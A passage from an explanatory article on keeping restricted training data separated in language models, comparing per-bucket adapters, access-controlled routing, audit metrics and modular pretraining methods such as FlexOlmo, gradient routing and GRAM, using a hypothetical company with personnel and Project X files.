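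The laboratories recognise at least part of this problem. Sandia Lab News reports that research will continue into how to stop the model from memorising or repeating the shared data. Neither that report nor Carlson describes the pilot data as classified, but an NNSA official told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need to train and retrain models on classified datasets. Federated learning could then reduce the need to move the data, but the agency would still have to decide who may use the trained model.

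### Law firms and banks

Businesses face the same choice with their confidential information. German gives a law firm's case documents and an investment bank's risk models as hypothetical examples.

Suppose a law firm has 300 open cases and lets lawyers read only the files for their own. Each case is a bucket, and few lawyers work on the same set of cases, so almost every lawyer has a different access policy. Many cases will have only a few hundred documents, which is very little to train on, and some will close before the firm has finished testing a model. Retrieval suits the firm much better than separate models. The firm can still train a shared model on its templates and published guidance, which every lawyer may read.

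A bank that wants to keep its trading and advisory divisions apart could train a separate model for each division and run them as separate deployments. This is relatively easy because each model would train on a large collection whose readers change slowly. But if advisers working on one merger aren't allowed to read the files on another, training the advisory model on either set of files would break the full-access rule.

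## A separate adapter for each bucket in fine-tuning

The example company's four separate models would all learn the same grammar and the same 10,000 general documents, and would differ only in what they learned from the restricted files. An adapter stores that difference separately, so all staff can share one base model.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. The model turns each token into a vector and multiplies it by one matrix after another. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in those matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves each matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

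W(new) = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. An engineer chooses the small number r, called the rank, in advance. Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same shape as W, so the model can add it to W. Training adjusts only A and B. B normally starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter has no effect.

Some of the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At a rank of 64, A and B have 262,144 numbers each, so the adapter adds about 3% to the matrix. Adapting all the large matrices in the model at that rank takes about 168 million parameters, or a third of a gigabyte, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. The drawback is that a low-rank adapter can make only a restricted kind of change to each matrix.

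### From training to answer

The company could set up the system in four steps:

1. It fine-tunes the base model on the 10,000 general documents, which everyone may read, and then freezes it, so that later training can't change its parameters.
2. It trains one adapter on the 2,000 personnel files and another on the 5,000 Project X files. While the program trains on personnel files, it updates only the personnel adapter.
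3. It records which adapter belongs to which bucket, in a table that ordinary users can't edit.
4. When someone asks a question, the service identifies them from their login, looks up their access policy and loads only the adapters they may use.

The service therefore answers an engineer's question with the base model and the Project X adapter. Daniel Voss's warning letter influenced only the personnel adapter, which the service hasn't loaded, so replacing the letter with a commendation would not change the engineer's answer. The 67 staff with no restricted access use the base model alone.

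Training covers each of the 17,000 documents once, whereas separate models would need to train on at least 24,000 documents, counting repeats. All users share one copy of the base model in the computer's fast memory. A company with 20 restricted buckets would need 20 adapters, although people who may read several buckets complicate that count.

The adapter files need their own access control lists. Anyone who had the base model and a copy of the personnel adapter could run the two together without going through the company's login. When the company moves to a better base model, it has to retrain the adapters, because they were trained to work with the old model's parameters.

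### Choosing adapters without leaking

A person with access to many buckets needs only a few of them for any one question, so the system has to choose which adapters to use. Many large models already contain a router that makes this kind of choice, but a router normally learns from all the training data. If the company trained one on all 17,000 documents, it would learn from the personnel files to send questions naming Voss to the personnel adapter. When an engineer asked about Voss, the service could block that adapter, but Voss's file would still affect the answer through the router's scores for the other adapters.

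Tiwari and colleagues set three requirements for a safe design. Each bucket may influence only one expert, a rule they call parameter isolation. The gate that picks experts may use information only from permitted buckets, and the same rule applies to the step that combines the experts' predictions. Their experts were adapters of an older kind, which inserts small extra layers into the model instead of adding to existing matrices. On GPT-2, these adapters had 14.1 million trainable parameters, compared with 117 million for full fine-tuning, and predicted text at most 0.1% worse.

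The simplest gate uses a label from the user that names a bucket. An engineer working in the Project X folder would supply this label automatically. The system measures in advance how well each expert predicts sample text from each bucket, then picks the permitted experts that did best on the named bucket. If the user names a forbidden bucket, the system returns an error.

Without a label, the gate has to guess the subject from the text. An encoder called BERT converts the opening of the user's text into a vector of 768 numbers, and the gate measures how similar this is to a vector for each permitted bucket. It then adds a bonus for larger buckets, whose experts are usually better trained:

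adjusted score = similarity + λ × (samples in this bucket / samples in all the buckets the asker may read)

The team set λ to 0.4. Suppose the company gives the general documents their own expert, and an engineer's question has a similarity of 0.55 to the general bucket and 0.72 to Project X. The adjusted scores are 0.55 + 0.4 × 10,000/15,000, or 0.82, and 0.72 + 0.4 × 5,000/15,000, or 0.85, so the Project X expert ranks higher. The formula divides by the 15,000 documents in these two buckets because dividing by the full 17,000 would let the number of personnel files affect the engineer's scores.

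For very large numbers of buckets, Tiwari and colleagues offer a faster gate that sorts similar buckets into groups and searches only the nearest group. It recalculates each group's centre from the permitted buckets every time, but it forms the groups in advance from the vectors of all the buckets. A change in a forbidden bucket could therefore regroup the permitted ones and alter which experts an engineer gets. This means the gate doesn't strictly meet the paper's own definition of non-interference, although the paper presents it as secure. The leak is probably tiny, but there is little reason to accept it, since the slower gate took only 0.16 seconds to search 10,000 buckets.

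### Combining the experts' predictions

Once the gate has picked its experts (three by default), the system runs each of them separately and averages their predictions for the next token. Experts that have predicted the text well so far count for more:

weight of an expert = p(text so far, under that expert) / sum of the same probability over all the chosen experts

If the Project X expert gave the text so far three times the probability that the general expert did, their weights are 75% and 25%. If the Project X expert then gives "June" a 30% chance of being the next word and the general expert gives it 2%, the combined chance is 23%. The calculation uses only numbers from permitted experts. The system can also blend the experts' parameters into a single expert so that it doesn't have to run several.

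### What the tests on Reddit and code found

Tiwari and colleagues simulated access control with public data. They trained GPT-2 on 50 Reddit communities and OPT, a model family from Meta, on 79 code repositories, treating each community or repository as a bucket. Then they drew hundreds of random access policies and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as it would be with 30 equally likely tokens.

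| Reduction in perplexity, compared with public pretraining only | Reddit | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, all buckets permitted | 38% | 44–62% |
| One model fine-tuned on everything, with no access control | 48% | about 75% |

Separation therefore kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning. But the 38% reduction is for a user with access to all 50 communities. For users with access to only one, the average reduction was 11.5%, largely because most of the test text came from communities whose experts they couldn't use.

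The gains depended little on having the matching expert. When the researchers barred the community that a test text came from but allowed many others, the best reduction in perplexity on Reddit fell by only about eight points. Much of what the experts learned must have been common to Reddit as a whole, such as its slang. This is encouraging if the goal is to pick up an organization's house style, but it makes lower perplexity weak evidence that a Project X expert has learned a specific fact, such as when the factory closes.

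In the slowest test, writing 500 tokens took 10.6 seconds instead of 10.4, an overhead of 1.9%. The delay was small because the team ran three experts in parallel on three graphics processors, which roughly triples the computation. In the speed test, the gate sampled only 100 tokens of the user's text before choosing experts, whereas the accuracy tests used the default of 10,000. Few employees type 10,000 tokens before asking something, so a company without labels will probably get less reliable choices than the perplexity figures imply. Blending the experts' parameters would avoid the extra computation, but it cut the best perplexity reduction on Reddit from 38% to 29%.

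### Measuring access advantage

Tiwari and colleagues measured general prediction. Jayaraman and colleagues, most of them at Oracle, tested whether adapters give different people different answers. They used LoRA on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

They call an answer relevant to a person if the model produced it using only parameters trained on buckets that person may read, plus parameters that no restricted bucket has affected. Their designs satisfy this by construction, provided that the login system identifies people correctly and nobody can edit their own access policy. Since a correct design can still have bugs in its software, the team also wanted something an auditor could measure from outside:

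access advantage = average of (score with the right buckets − score with unrelated buckets)

The average is taken over questions about the right buckets, and the two sets of buckets may not overlap. An auditor would log in as a test user cleared for Project X and ask a set of questions about Project X, then log in as a user cleared only for personnel files and repeat the same questions. The auditor accepts the system if the advantage reaches a chosen threshold, α.

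In one version, the utility gap index, the score is the quality of the answers. If the model answers 70% of the questions correctly for the Project X user and 12% for the personnel user, the gap is 0.58. The other version, the domain distinguishability index, uses membership inference. With the Project X adapter loaded, the auditor tests whether the Project X files look like training data and the personnel files don't. The result is usually an AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike in ordinary privacy research, a high AUC is the desired result here, because the Project X files are supposed to influence the answers given to someone who may read them.

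The researchers ran both measures on five public datasets, each divided by subject into three to ten buckets. With one adapter active, the accuracy gap reached about 0.50 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on ten subjects. The gap depends heavily on how different the buckets are. It was close to zero on PubMedQA, a collection of medical articles that the researchers had split by computer into ten similar groups, even though the right adapter was active. The distinguishability index worked better on these articles, with its most sensitive test reaching an AUC of 1.00.

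Most of the accuracy gap on SimpleQA must come from questions that the adapters had trained on. In Llama, the separate adapters answered 55% of the training questions correctly but only 2% of new ones. A single adapter trained on all ten subjects answered 52% and 17% correctly. Low scores on new SimpleQA questions are expected because they ask about new facts, but splitting the data still reduced accuracy on them from 17% to 2%. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute this drop to the small amount of training data for each adapter, about 400 questions on average.

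*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing a model's parameters by permission is impractical because restricted knowledge can't be cleanly separated from general ability. The SimpleQA result supports this objection for small buckets. But with news articles, where about 45,000 training examples were split among four adapters, separate adapters did as well on new material as a single shared adapter. So the company's 5,000 Project X files may be enough to train a separate adapter, but 200 legal opinions may be too few.

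### Three ways to serve someone with several buckets

The engineers and the personnel staff each need only one adapter. The three executives may read both restricted buckets. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways of serving users who can read more than one bucket.

The cheapest, which they call Activate, loads both adapters and averages their effects inside the model. For two adapters, each matrix in effect becomes:

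W + ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

Merge combines the trained adapters into one beforehand. The team's preferred merging method first expresses the adapters in a shared set of directions, so that they interfere less when added. Union trains a new adapter on the documents from both buckets.

The table gives the accuracy gap on Llama 3.1 8B for a user with two buckets.

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
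| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| WMDP (multiple-choice questions on weapons) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Union scored highest every time, and the Mistral results show the same pattern. The low scores for Activate and Merge mean that the permitted adapters were no longer much use to the person entitled to them, not that anything leaked.

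Performance declines because the adapters interfere with each other. The Project X adapter was trained to work alone. With both adapters active, each matrix receives half of the Project X correction and half of the personnel correction, and for a question about Project X the personnel half is mostly noise. The next layer then receives a vector unlike those in either adapter's training, and the errors build up. Jayaraman and colleagues describe the decline beyond two buckets as catastrophic for Activate. Merge performed better with three or more buckets but also got steadily worse, while Union still worked well with more than four.

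Tiwari and colleagues, by contrast, found that access to more buckets improved predictions. Differences in design and scoring help reconcile the two results. Tiwari's system runs each expert separately and averages only the final predictions, so the experts can't interfere with one another's internal calculations, and the gate leaves out most of the irrelevant ones. When the team blended parameters instead, they also lost accuracy. The studies also scored their systems differently, and a system can predict Reddit comments slightly better without being able to produce an exact name or date.

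Neither team tested questions that need one fact from each of two buckets, such as an executive's question about how many more staff Project X will need. Union is the safest choice for the executives because its adapter has at least learned from both sets of files together.

Union's drawback is that the number of combinations can double with every bucket, as it does for separate models. For the executives, the company would have to train on all 7,000 restricted files a second time. That brings the total to 24,000 documents, the same as for separate models, so Union saves no training here. It still saves space, because a hundred rank-64 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B would take about 34 gigabytes, compared with about 1,600 for a hundred full copies.

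Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations than the theoretical maximum. That is plausible for a company with a few departments, but at the law firm with 300 open cases, nearly every lawyer would need a separate adapter. The team acknowledges that its approach doesn't suit deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps.

### What a high distinguishability score leaves open

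Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that the distinguishability index is the better of their two measures. With two SimpleQA buckets, the basic test still had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 for all three methods, although the accuracy gap had collapsed for two of them. The index also detects gross failures. When the researchers trained one shared adapter on everything and used a short instruction in the prompt to tell it which bucket to use, the AUC was about 0.5 on most of the datasets, so the instruction had not separated the buckets there.

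A high score shows that the intended adapter was active. That is less than showing that nothing leaked. Suppose someone at the company puts 50 personnel files into the Project X training set by mistake, Voss's letter among them. An auditor then compares the Project X files with all 2,000 personnel files. In the best case for the test, it ranks every Project X file above the 1,950 personnel files that the adapter never saw, and can only guess between Project X files and the other 50:

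AUC = 0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.9875

The company would see a score of 0.99, higher than the basic test gave for SimpleQA when everything was working properly, even though any of the 20 engineers could extract the letter from the model.

A base model that had already trained on a restricted file would be even harder to detect. The most sensitive test on PubMedQA compares the system's loss on each text with the base model's. If the base model had trained on Voss's letter, both losses would be low and the difference between them small. The letter would look like a file the system had never seen, and every employee would have access to a model that had memorised it.

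The index also provides little information about the gate. An auditor can use it to confirm that the Project X adapter was active, but can't tell from it whether personnel files influenced the decision to activate that adapter.

The company could test for the forbidden bucket more directly by keeping some personnel files out of all training, then logging in as an engineer and checking whether the system treats the personnel files used in training differently from those held back. If the separation works, the AUC should be about 0.5. This would catch the 50 misplaced files if the auditor tested them as a group, though a single misplaced letter could still go unnoticed among 2,000. The test is also only as good as the membership inference it relies on, a limitation Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge for their own index. The company would still need the list of files used to train each adapter.

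### AdapterSwap, AC-LoRA and secure-inference

*AdapterSwap*, an earlier system that William Fleshman and colleagues presented in October 2024, applied access-controlled adapters to collections that keep changing. New documents can go into new adapters without changing the old ones, and removing data requires discarding or retraining only the adapters trained on it. Jayaraman and colleagues credit AdapterSwap as an initial step, but point out that it explores only one mechanism and has no formal way to evaluate access control.

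*AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) describes a system for choosing and combining adapters. The system finds permitted adapters whose training data resembles the question and, if it finds several, weights their responses by similarity. This avoids training a router, which could learn from forbidden buckets. On two datasets, the system matched or beat leading methods of mixing adapters. The researchers also applied the design to data other than text. A company could add a bucket by training one adapter and storing the information needed to match it with questions.

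IBM's secure-inference project implements this idea as open-source software for companies that run their own models. *Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes a gateway placed in front of the model. The gateway checks the user's login, compares their role, department and clearance with the company's policies, and sends the question to the model with a suitable adapter. In the paper's example, an engineer who asks for database code gets an answer based on the company's own software, while a contractor who asks the same question gets general programming advice from the base model.

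The gateway matters because all the guarantees above depend on something outside the model identifying the user correctly. The post gives no test results and overstates some of its claims. It claims that unauthorised users can't reach restricted adapters "under any circumstances", which is true only if the gateway has no bugs and the policies contain no mistakes. It also argues that retrieval falls short where document-level permissions are too coarse. But adapters are coarser still, since an adapter gives access to a whole bucket or none of it, while retrieval can give a user a single document.

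The order of the checks also matters. In the engineer's example, the gateway checks permission before it matches the question to an adapter. If a company reversed the order, a contractor might notice that questions about one unannounced product always got a vague answer from the base model, and conclude that the product had a restricted adapter.

IBM's team says the system picks the single best adapter for each question. That works for an engineer, but an executive who asked about staffing for Project X would get an answer from either the project's plans or the personnel files, unless the company had also trained an adapter on both.

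## Pretraining in separate buckets

An adapter makes a small correction to a finished model, which limits how much it can learn. That may be enough for the example company, but a hospital group's records or a software firm's code can run to billions of words, which could teach a model skills as well as facts. Several research teams have therefore tried to keep buckets separate during pretraining.

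### Why pretraining is harder to divide

Pretraining takes far more text than fine-tuning. The company's 17,000 documents come to about 23 million tokens if each has a thousand words, while one of the projects below trained each bucket's part of the model on 50 billion tokens. Nobody can check the permissions on that much text by hand, so some documents will have the wrong label.

Documents on the same subject can also have different permissions. The reasons for Project X's delay may appear in engineers' reports, in personnel files about vacant posts and in a newsletter open to everyone. If most of an organisation's writing about engineering is restricted, a model that doesn't use it may be weak at engineering in general, even on questions about permitted documents.

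Finally, the parts of the model have to work together. In ordinary training, they adjust to each other as they train together. Parts trained on separate buckets don't adjust to each other, which is why two adapters that worked well alone did so badly when Jayaraman and colleagues averaged them. Training a router on all the buckets would coordinate the parts but, as with adapters, could leak restricted information.

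### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, a component called attention lets every token take in information from the tokens before it. A feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feedforward networks in each layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

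The router holds one list of numbers for each expert. To score expert i for a token with vector x, it multiplies the expert's list rᵢ by x, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

sᵢ = rᵢ · x

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The layer's output is the sum of wᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the experts with the highest scores, where Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output. Only a few experts run for each token, so the model can have a very large number of parameters without becoming slow.

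Normally all the experts learn from the same documents. Any of them may have learned from Daniel Voss's warning letter, so switching one off would not protect the letter's contents.

### FlexOlmo, step by step

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, changed the training so that each expert learns from one owner's data. They had in mind organisations such as hospitals and banks that can't hand their files to anyone else, but the same design can separate buckets within one organisation. It works as follows:

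1. The team pretrains an ordinary model on public text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert beside the public one in every layer. The two start out identical.
3. The owner trains the second expert and its router entry on the private data. Everything else stays frozen, including the public expert and its router entry.
4. The owners hand over their experts and router entries, and a program joins the entries into one router. The combined model can then answer questions without further training.
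5. To exclude a data set, the operator removes its expert and its router entry.

Each private expert is trained alongside the same frozen public expert, which the team expected would also help the private experts work together. In tests, the standard design averaged 46.7, compared with 38.8 without this coordinated training.

Each router entry starts as the average of vectors representing a sample of the owner's documents, and training refines it. During training, the router only compares a private expert with the public one. The team therefore subtracts a small amount from every private expert's score so that the combined model uses a private expert only when it has a clear advantage.

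Only the public model is pretrained from scratch. It has seven billion parameters, and the team trained it on a trillion tokens, which took 512 high-end graphics processors three days. This first and largest stage uses no restricted text. Each private expert comes from continued pretraining of the finished public model on another 50 billion tokens. FlexOlmo is therefore closer to the adapters of the previous section than the word "pretraining" suggests, but its parts are much bigger. The final model has 37 billion parameters, so each private expert has about 4.3 billion, roughly 25 times as many as a rank-64 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B.

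### What separation costs in FlexOlmo

The team used seven public data sets as stand-ins for private ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. They also ran a smaller experiment, with three of these sets and the public text, to compare against joint training.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (mathematics) | 42.5 |
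| FlexOlmo, router entries simply joined | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with extra router training | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

Separation thus did not lower the score when both methods had the same amount of computation, but lowered it by about four points when joint training had enough computation to use all the data. With all seven private sets, the average score over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4. This is a relative gain of 24%, well below the 41% in the paper's abstract.

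The gains were largest where the public model was weakest. Its score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 in mathematics and from 1.1 to 17.2 in coding, but only from 55.9 to 60.4 on a broad test of general knowledge. An organisation has more to gain if its restricted files contain examples of a skill that is rare in public text than if they are mostly letters and meeting minutes.

FlexOlmo also avoids the main weakness of adapters, which work less well for people allowed to read several buckets. It grew from four experts to eight just by adding the new ones, and the combined model usually matched or beat the best single expert. A company with 20 restricted buckets would need 20 experts, and could switch on any combination of them without training a separate model for it. The three executives would have both the personnel and the Project X experts.

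The tests are easier than office use would be in two ways. The data sets differ by subject, so the router can usually pick the right expert, such as the one for mathematics, from a question's wording. In an office, the wording of a question about Project X staffing doesn't show whether the answer is in the personnel files or the engineers' plans. The benchmarks also measure skills, and don't include questions that need one fact from each of two private sets.

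Shi and colleagues also tested for extraction. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, which the expert had trained on three times. They counted a document as extracted if any of ten attempts produced a close match to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the set | 0.1% |
| Mathematics expert as a separate model | 1.6% |
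| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The 0.1% consists of texts whose openings largely determine what follows. The other two figures show what people with access to the expert could extract, so they matter most to an owner who lends an expert to outsiders. The team recommends adding noise during the expert's training when the data is sensitive. The test did not cover the combined model without the mathematics expert, which is the version people without permission would use. That version has to rely on its design for protection.

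### When leaving out an expert is enough

FlexOlmo can satisfy non-interference exactly. Each private expert and its router entry depend only on the public model and one bucket. If the personnel expert and its router entry are absent, the personnel files have not influenced any part of the model that remains.

To exclude an expert, the operator has to remove its router entry before the router calculates its weights. Suppose the scores for a token are 1 for the public expert, 2 for Project X and 1 for personnel. With all three, the weights are 21%, 58% and 21%. An engineer's version should have only the first two, with weights of 27% and 73%. If the operator left the personnel entry in place and only discarded that expert's output, Project X would keep its weight of 58%, so the personnel entry, which comes from the personnel files, would still affect the engineer's answer.

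The extra router training is a less obvious problem. It uses only public text, but a program chooses that text for its resemblance to each private data set. The team then adjusts all the router entries together on the combined selection. If the personnel files changed, the program might choose different public text, which would slightly change the engineers' router entries.

The effect is probably tiny, and the company can avoid it by skipping the extra training, which added only about one point in Shi and colleagues' tests. It could also train a separate router for each access policy, using public text chosen for only the permitted buckets. With three experts and the dimensions of FlexOlmo's public model, a router has fewer than 400,000 numbers, so storing several is easy.

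### Does the router need to see private data?

Later work has questioned how well experts work together when the router has never trained on their private data. In *MetaMoE*, Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) argue that the public text FlexOlmo uses to train the router is too repetitive. Picking the public samples most similar to a private set tends to produce many near-copies that represent only part of that set. The experts also never train on the public samples used to coordinate them.

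Jiang and colleagues choose samples that are both relevant and varied. For a candidate set S of public samples, they maximise:

score(S) = 2 × (sum of log rᵢ over S) + log det(L)

Here rᵢ measures how closely sample i resembles the private data, and L is a table of similarities between the samples in S. Its determinant, det(L), is close to zero when two samples are nearly the same, so duplicates lower the score. Each owner trains an expert on the private data and 500 of these samples. A new router also uses the whole passage when it assigns a token to an expert. Finally, the team trains the router and all the experts together on all the owners' public samples.

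They tested the method on three sets of common-sense questions, with one expert for each set.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.5% | 67.6% |
| FlexOlmo | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Averaging the experts' parameters | 73.6% | 80.5% |
| MetaMoE | 74.4% | 81.6% |
| Joint training on all the private data | 75.2% | 81.3% |

The objection has some merit, since FlexOlmo did worse here than averaging the experts. Just giving FlexOlmo more varied public samples raised its accuracy by 0.9 points on the smaller model and 2.3 on the larger. But this comparison used fine-tuning with low-rank adapters on three similar sets of questions, whereas FlexOlmo's own tests, in which averaging did poorly, used billions of tokens on very different subjects.

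MetaMoE is a step backwards for access control because its final stage trains the experts together, so the adjustments to one depend on what the others produce. The personnel files would influence the Project X expert's parameters, and removing the personnel expert afterwards would not undo that influence.

The paper's privacy analysis covers what each owner reveals by taking part. Jiang and colleagues show, for example, that replacing one private document can change a router entry only slightly. The list of chosen public samples can also reveal private information, because the choice depends on the private files, although Jiang and colleagues state that the list carries none because the samples are public. If the Project X files led the program to pick dozens of public articles about closing factories, someone who saw only the list could infer something about the plan.

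### Experts that drift apart

Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *DISTMOE*, see a different cause of poor cooperation. Experts trained alone can produce outputs of very different sizes, and their router scores are not on a common scale. If h is the public expert's output and Δᵢ is the difference between private expert i's output and h, the output of a layer is:

output = h + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

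An expert with a very large Δ can dominate the result even when the router gives it a modest weight. The team therefore adds a second stage of training, in which each owner freezes its expert and trains a small layer on top of it, along with the router entries. This stage pushes the differences from the public expert towards a standard size and spread. It uses the owner's data and some public data, but nothing from other owners.

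The second stage almost eliminated the mismatch in scale between experts, cutting a measure of that variation from 0.181 to 0.009. The effect on the answers was smaller. On five tests of questions about images, DistMoE beat FlexOlmo by 0.2 to 1.1 points with a language model of 1.8 billion parameters, and by 0.2 to 5.5 points with one of 2.7 billion. With the smaller model, a router trained on samples pooled from all the owners beat DistMoE by one to three points, so training the router on private data still has some benefit.

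Singha and colleagues say that the method keeps data with its owner but offers no formal privacy guarantee. Whether it meets non-interference depends on how the operator combines the routers. Every owner adjusts a separate copy of the public expert's router entry, and the basic version of DistMoE averages these copies. If the average included the personnel copy, the personnel files would slightly influence everyone's answers.

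The team describes another way to join the routers, which sets the public expert's score to zero and gives each private expert its own score minus the public score in its owner's router. An engineer's version then needs no numbers from the personnel router, so the separation can be exact. On the larger model, this method raised accuracy on one test from 80.5% to 82.2% and lowered it on another from 41.9% to 41.3%. The team introduced it to improve accuracy, but it is also the better choice for access control.

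Their removal tests show why benchmark scores are a poor check on separation. Removing the expert trained on GQA, a set of questions about images, cut accuracy on that subject from 55.4% to 43.4%. But removing the TextVQA expert, trained on questions about text in images, raised accuracy on its subject from 42.7% to 45.2%. The other experts evidently covered that subject well enough. An auditor who expected a drop after every removal would wrongly conclude that this one had failed.

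### Steering documents into chosen parameters

Separate experts depend on correct labels. If someone puts 50 personnel files into the general bucket by mistake, the part of the model that everyone uses learns from them as it would from any other text. Research that began in 2024 tries to limit this damage by training one network on everything while controlling which parameters learn from which documents.

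Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking parts of the gradient. Each document has a mask, which in the simplest case is a list of ones and zeros that says which parameters may learn from it. In terms of the earlier update rule:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + … + mₙgₙ) / n

Here mᵢ is the mask for document i, multiplied entry by entry with the document's gradient gᵢ. The mask for a personnel file would have ones for a reserved group of parameters and zeros elsewhere. After training, the operator deletes the reserved group to get a version for staff without access. Cloud and colleagues apply their masks slightly earlier in the calculation, to the signals that pass backwards between layers, but the purpose is the same.

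In one test, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They directed what the model learned from those stories into extra neurons, then deleted the neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed the subject more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training. The largest model they used for this kind of removal had 0.7 billion parameters.

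The researchers attribute this to absorption, in which parameters that specialise in a subject also pick up much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. In another experiment, they steered only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal vectors, and related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much still escapes. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and steered the Spanish into a small set of parameters that they later deleted. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Afterwards the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 tokens of it:

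leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Leaving the labelled text out of training would give a leakage of 1 by this measure, because the model would learn normally from every unlabelled story. The method's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. In another test, the method removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. It slowed learning on other subjects by about 5%, and the model needed as much text to relearn biology as a model that had never trained on biology or related subjects needed to learn it.

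A leakage of 0.7% is small, but it is an average over a whole language. A single salary in a mislabelled file might leak in full or not at all, so the average is a poor guide to that risk.

### One training run for many permissions

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) took the approach furthest. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each layer a large shared network and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. The label on each batch of training text determines which module takes part, so there is no learned router. The operator decides which modules to switch on when the model answers questions.

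To keep dangerous abilities from untrusted users, researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then scored how well the model predicted text on each subject. A score of 1 means it did as well as an ordinary model trained on all the data, and 0.6 means it did as well as that model after 60% of its training.

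One run of GRAM closely matched five models trained separately on different selections of the data, and took a fifth of the computation. When the team labelled only half the text, GRAM lowered the score on subjects it was meant to remove to 0.60. Leaving out the labelled text lowered it only to 0.85, as did using adapters on a frozen model. GRAM was also better than adapters when several modules were active at once, which is what the executives would need, though the team isn't sure why.

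Further tests covered models of up to five billion parameters, the largest so far for this family of methods, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM's results stayed close to those of the separately trained models at every size, and with both methods, larger models were less capable on removed subjects. None of the models were trained further to become assistants, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether such training would weaken the separation.

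GRAM reduces leakage but does not satisfy non-interference. In the 800-million-parameter test, each batch of restricted text had a 50% chance of updating the shared parameters as well as its own module. At the company, about half the personnel files would therefore update the parameters everyone uses in each training pass. Restricted text also affects the shared parameters indirectly. Training switches on a random module for a fifth of the general batches, and the shared parameters adjust to what that module has learned.

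Setting both chances to zero would make the separation exact if every label were correct. But the method would then amount to training adapters alongside the base model, and it could not absorb unlabelled files. With complete labels, adapters on a frozen model did about as well as GRAM, at least when only one adapter was active at a time and there was little restricted text. A company that trusts its access lists therefore has little reason to accept GRAM's leakage. GRAM suits an organisation that knows many of its labels are wrong or missing and can tolerate a small amount of leakage throughout.

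In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2026) show that separate parameters can hold rare facts as well as broad subjects. They choose small blocks from a bank of up to 21 billion parameters according to the topic of the text, and attach them to a shared model. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 17% without these blocks and 83% with them on questions about the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned chemical elements.

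The paper notes that an operator could restrict access to particular blocks, although privacy isn't its focus. In the main design, the shared model learns from every document and the blocks follow topics instead of permissions, so withholding a block would reduce leakage but not eliminate it. Some experiments instead added blocks to a model that was already trained and frozen. That version could separate buckets exactly if the frozen model were public and each bucket had its own set of blocks, but nobody appears to have tested this.

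### A secret key that rearranges the weights

All these designs protect restricted knowledge by withholding some of the parameters. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) wanted to publish every parameter and still keep some abilities private. In their tiered language models, a secret key specifies which parameters to swap with one another. Anyone can run the published model, but someone with the key can first rearrange about 5% of the parameters to get a model with additional knowledge.

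Adding a key after ordinary pretraining doesn't work, because pretraining fits each parameter to one particular place in the model. When the team randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an open model that was already trained, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They also fine-tuned an ordinary small model in its rearranged form, but it recovered only partly and remained worse on general text than a model prepared for the key from the start.

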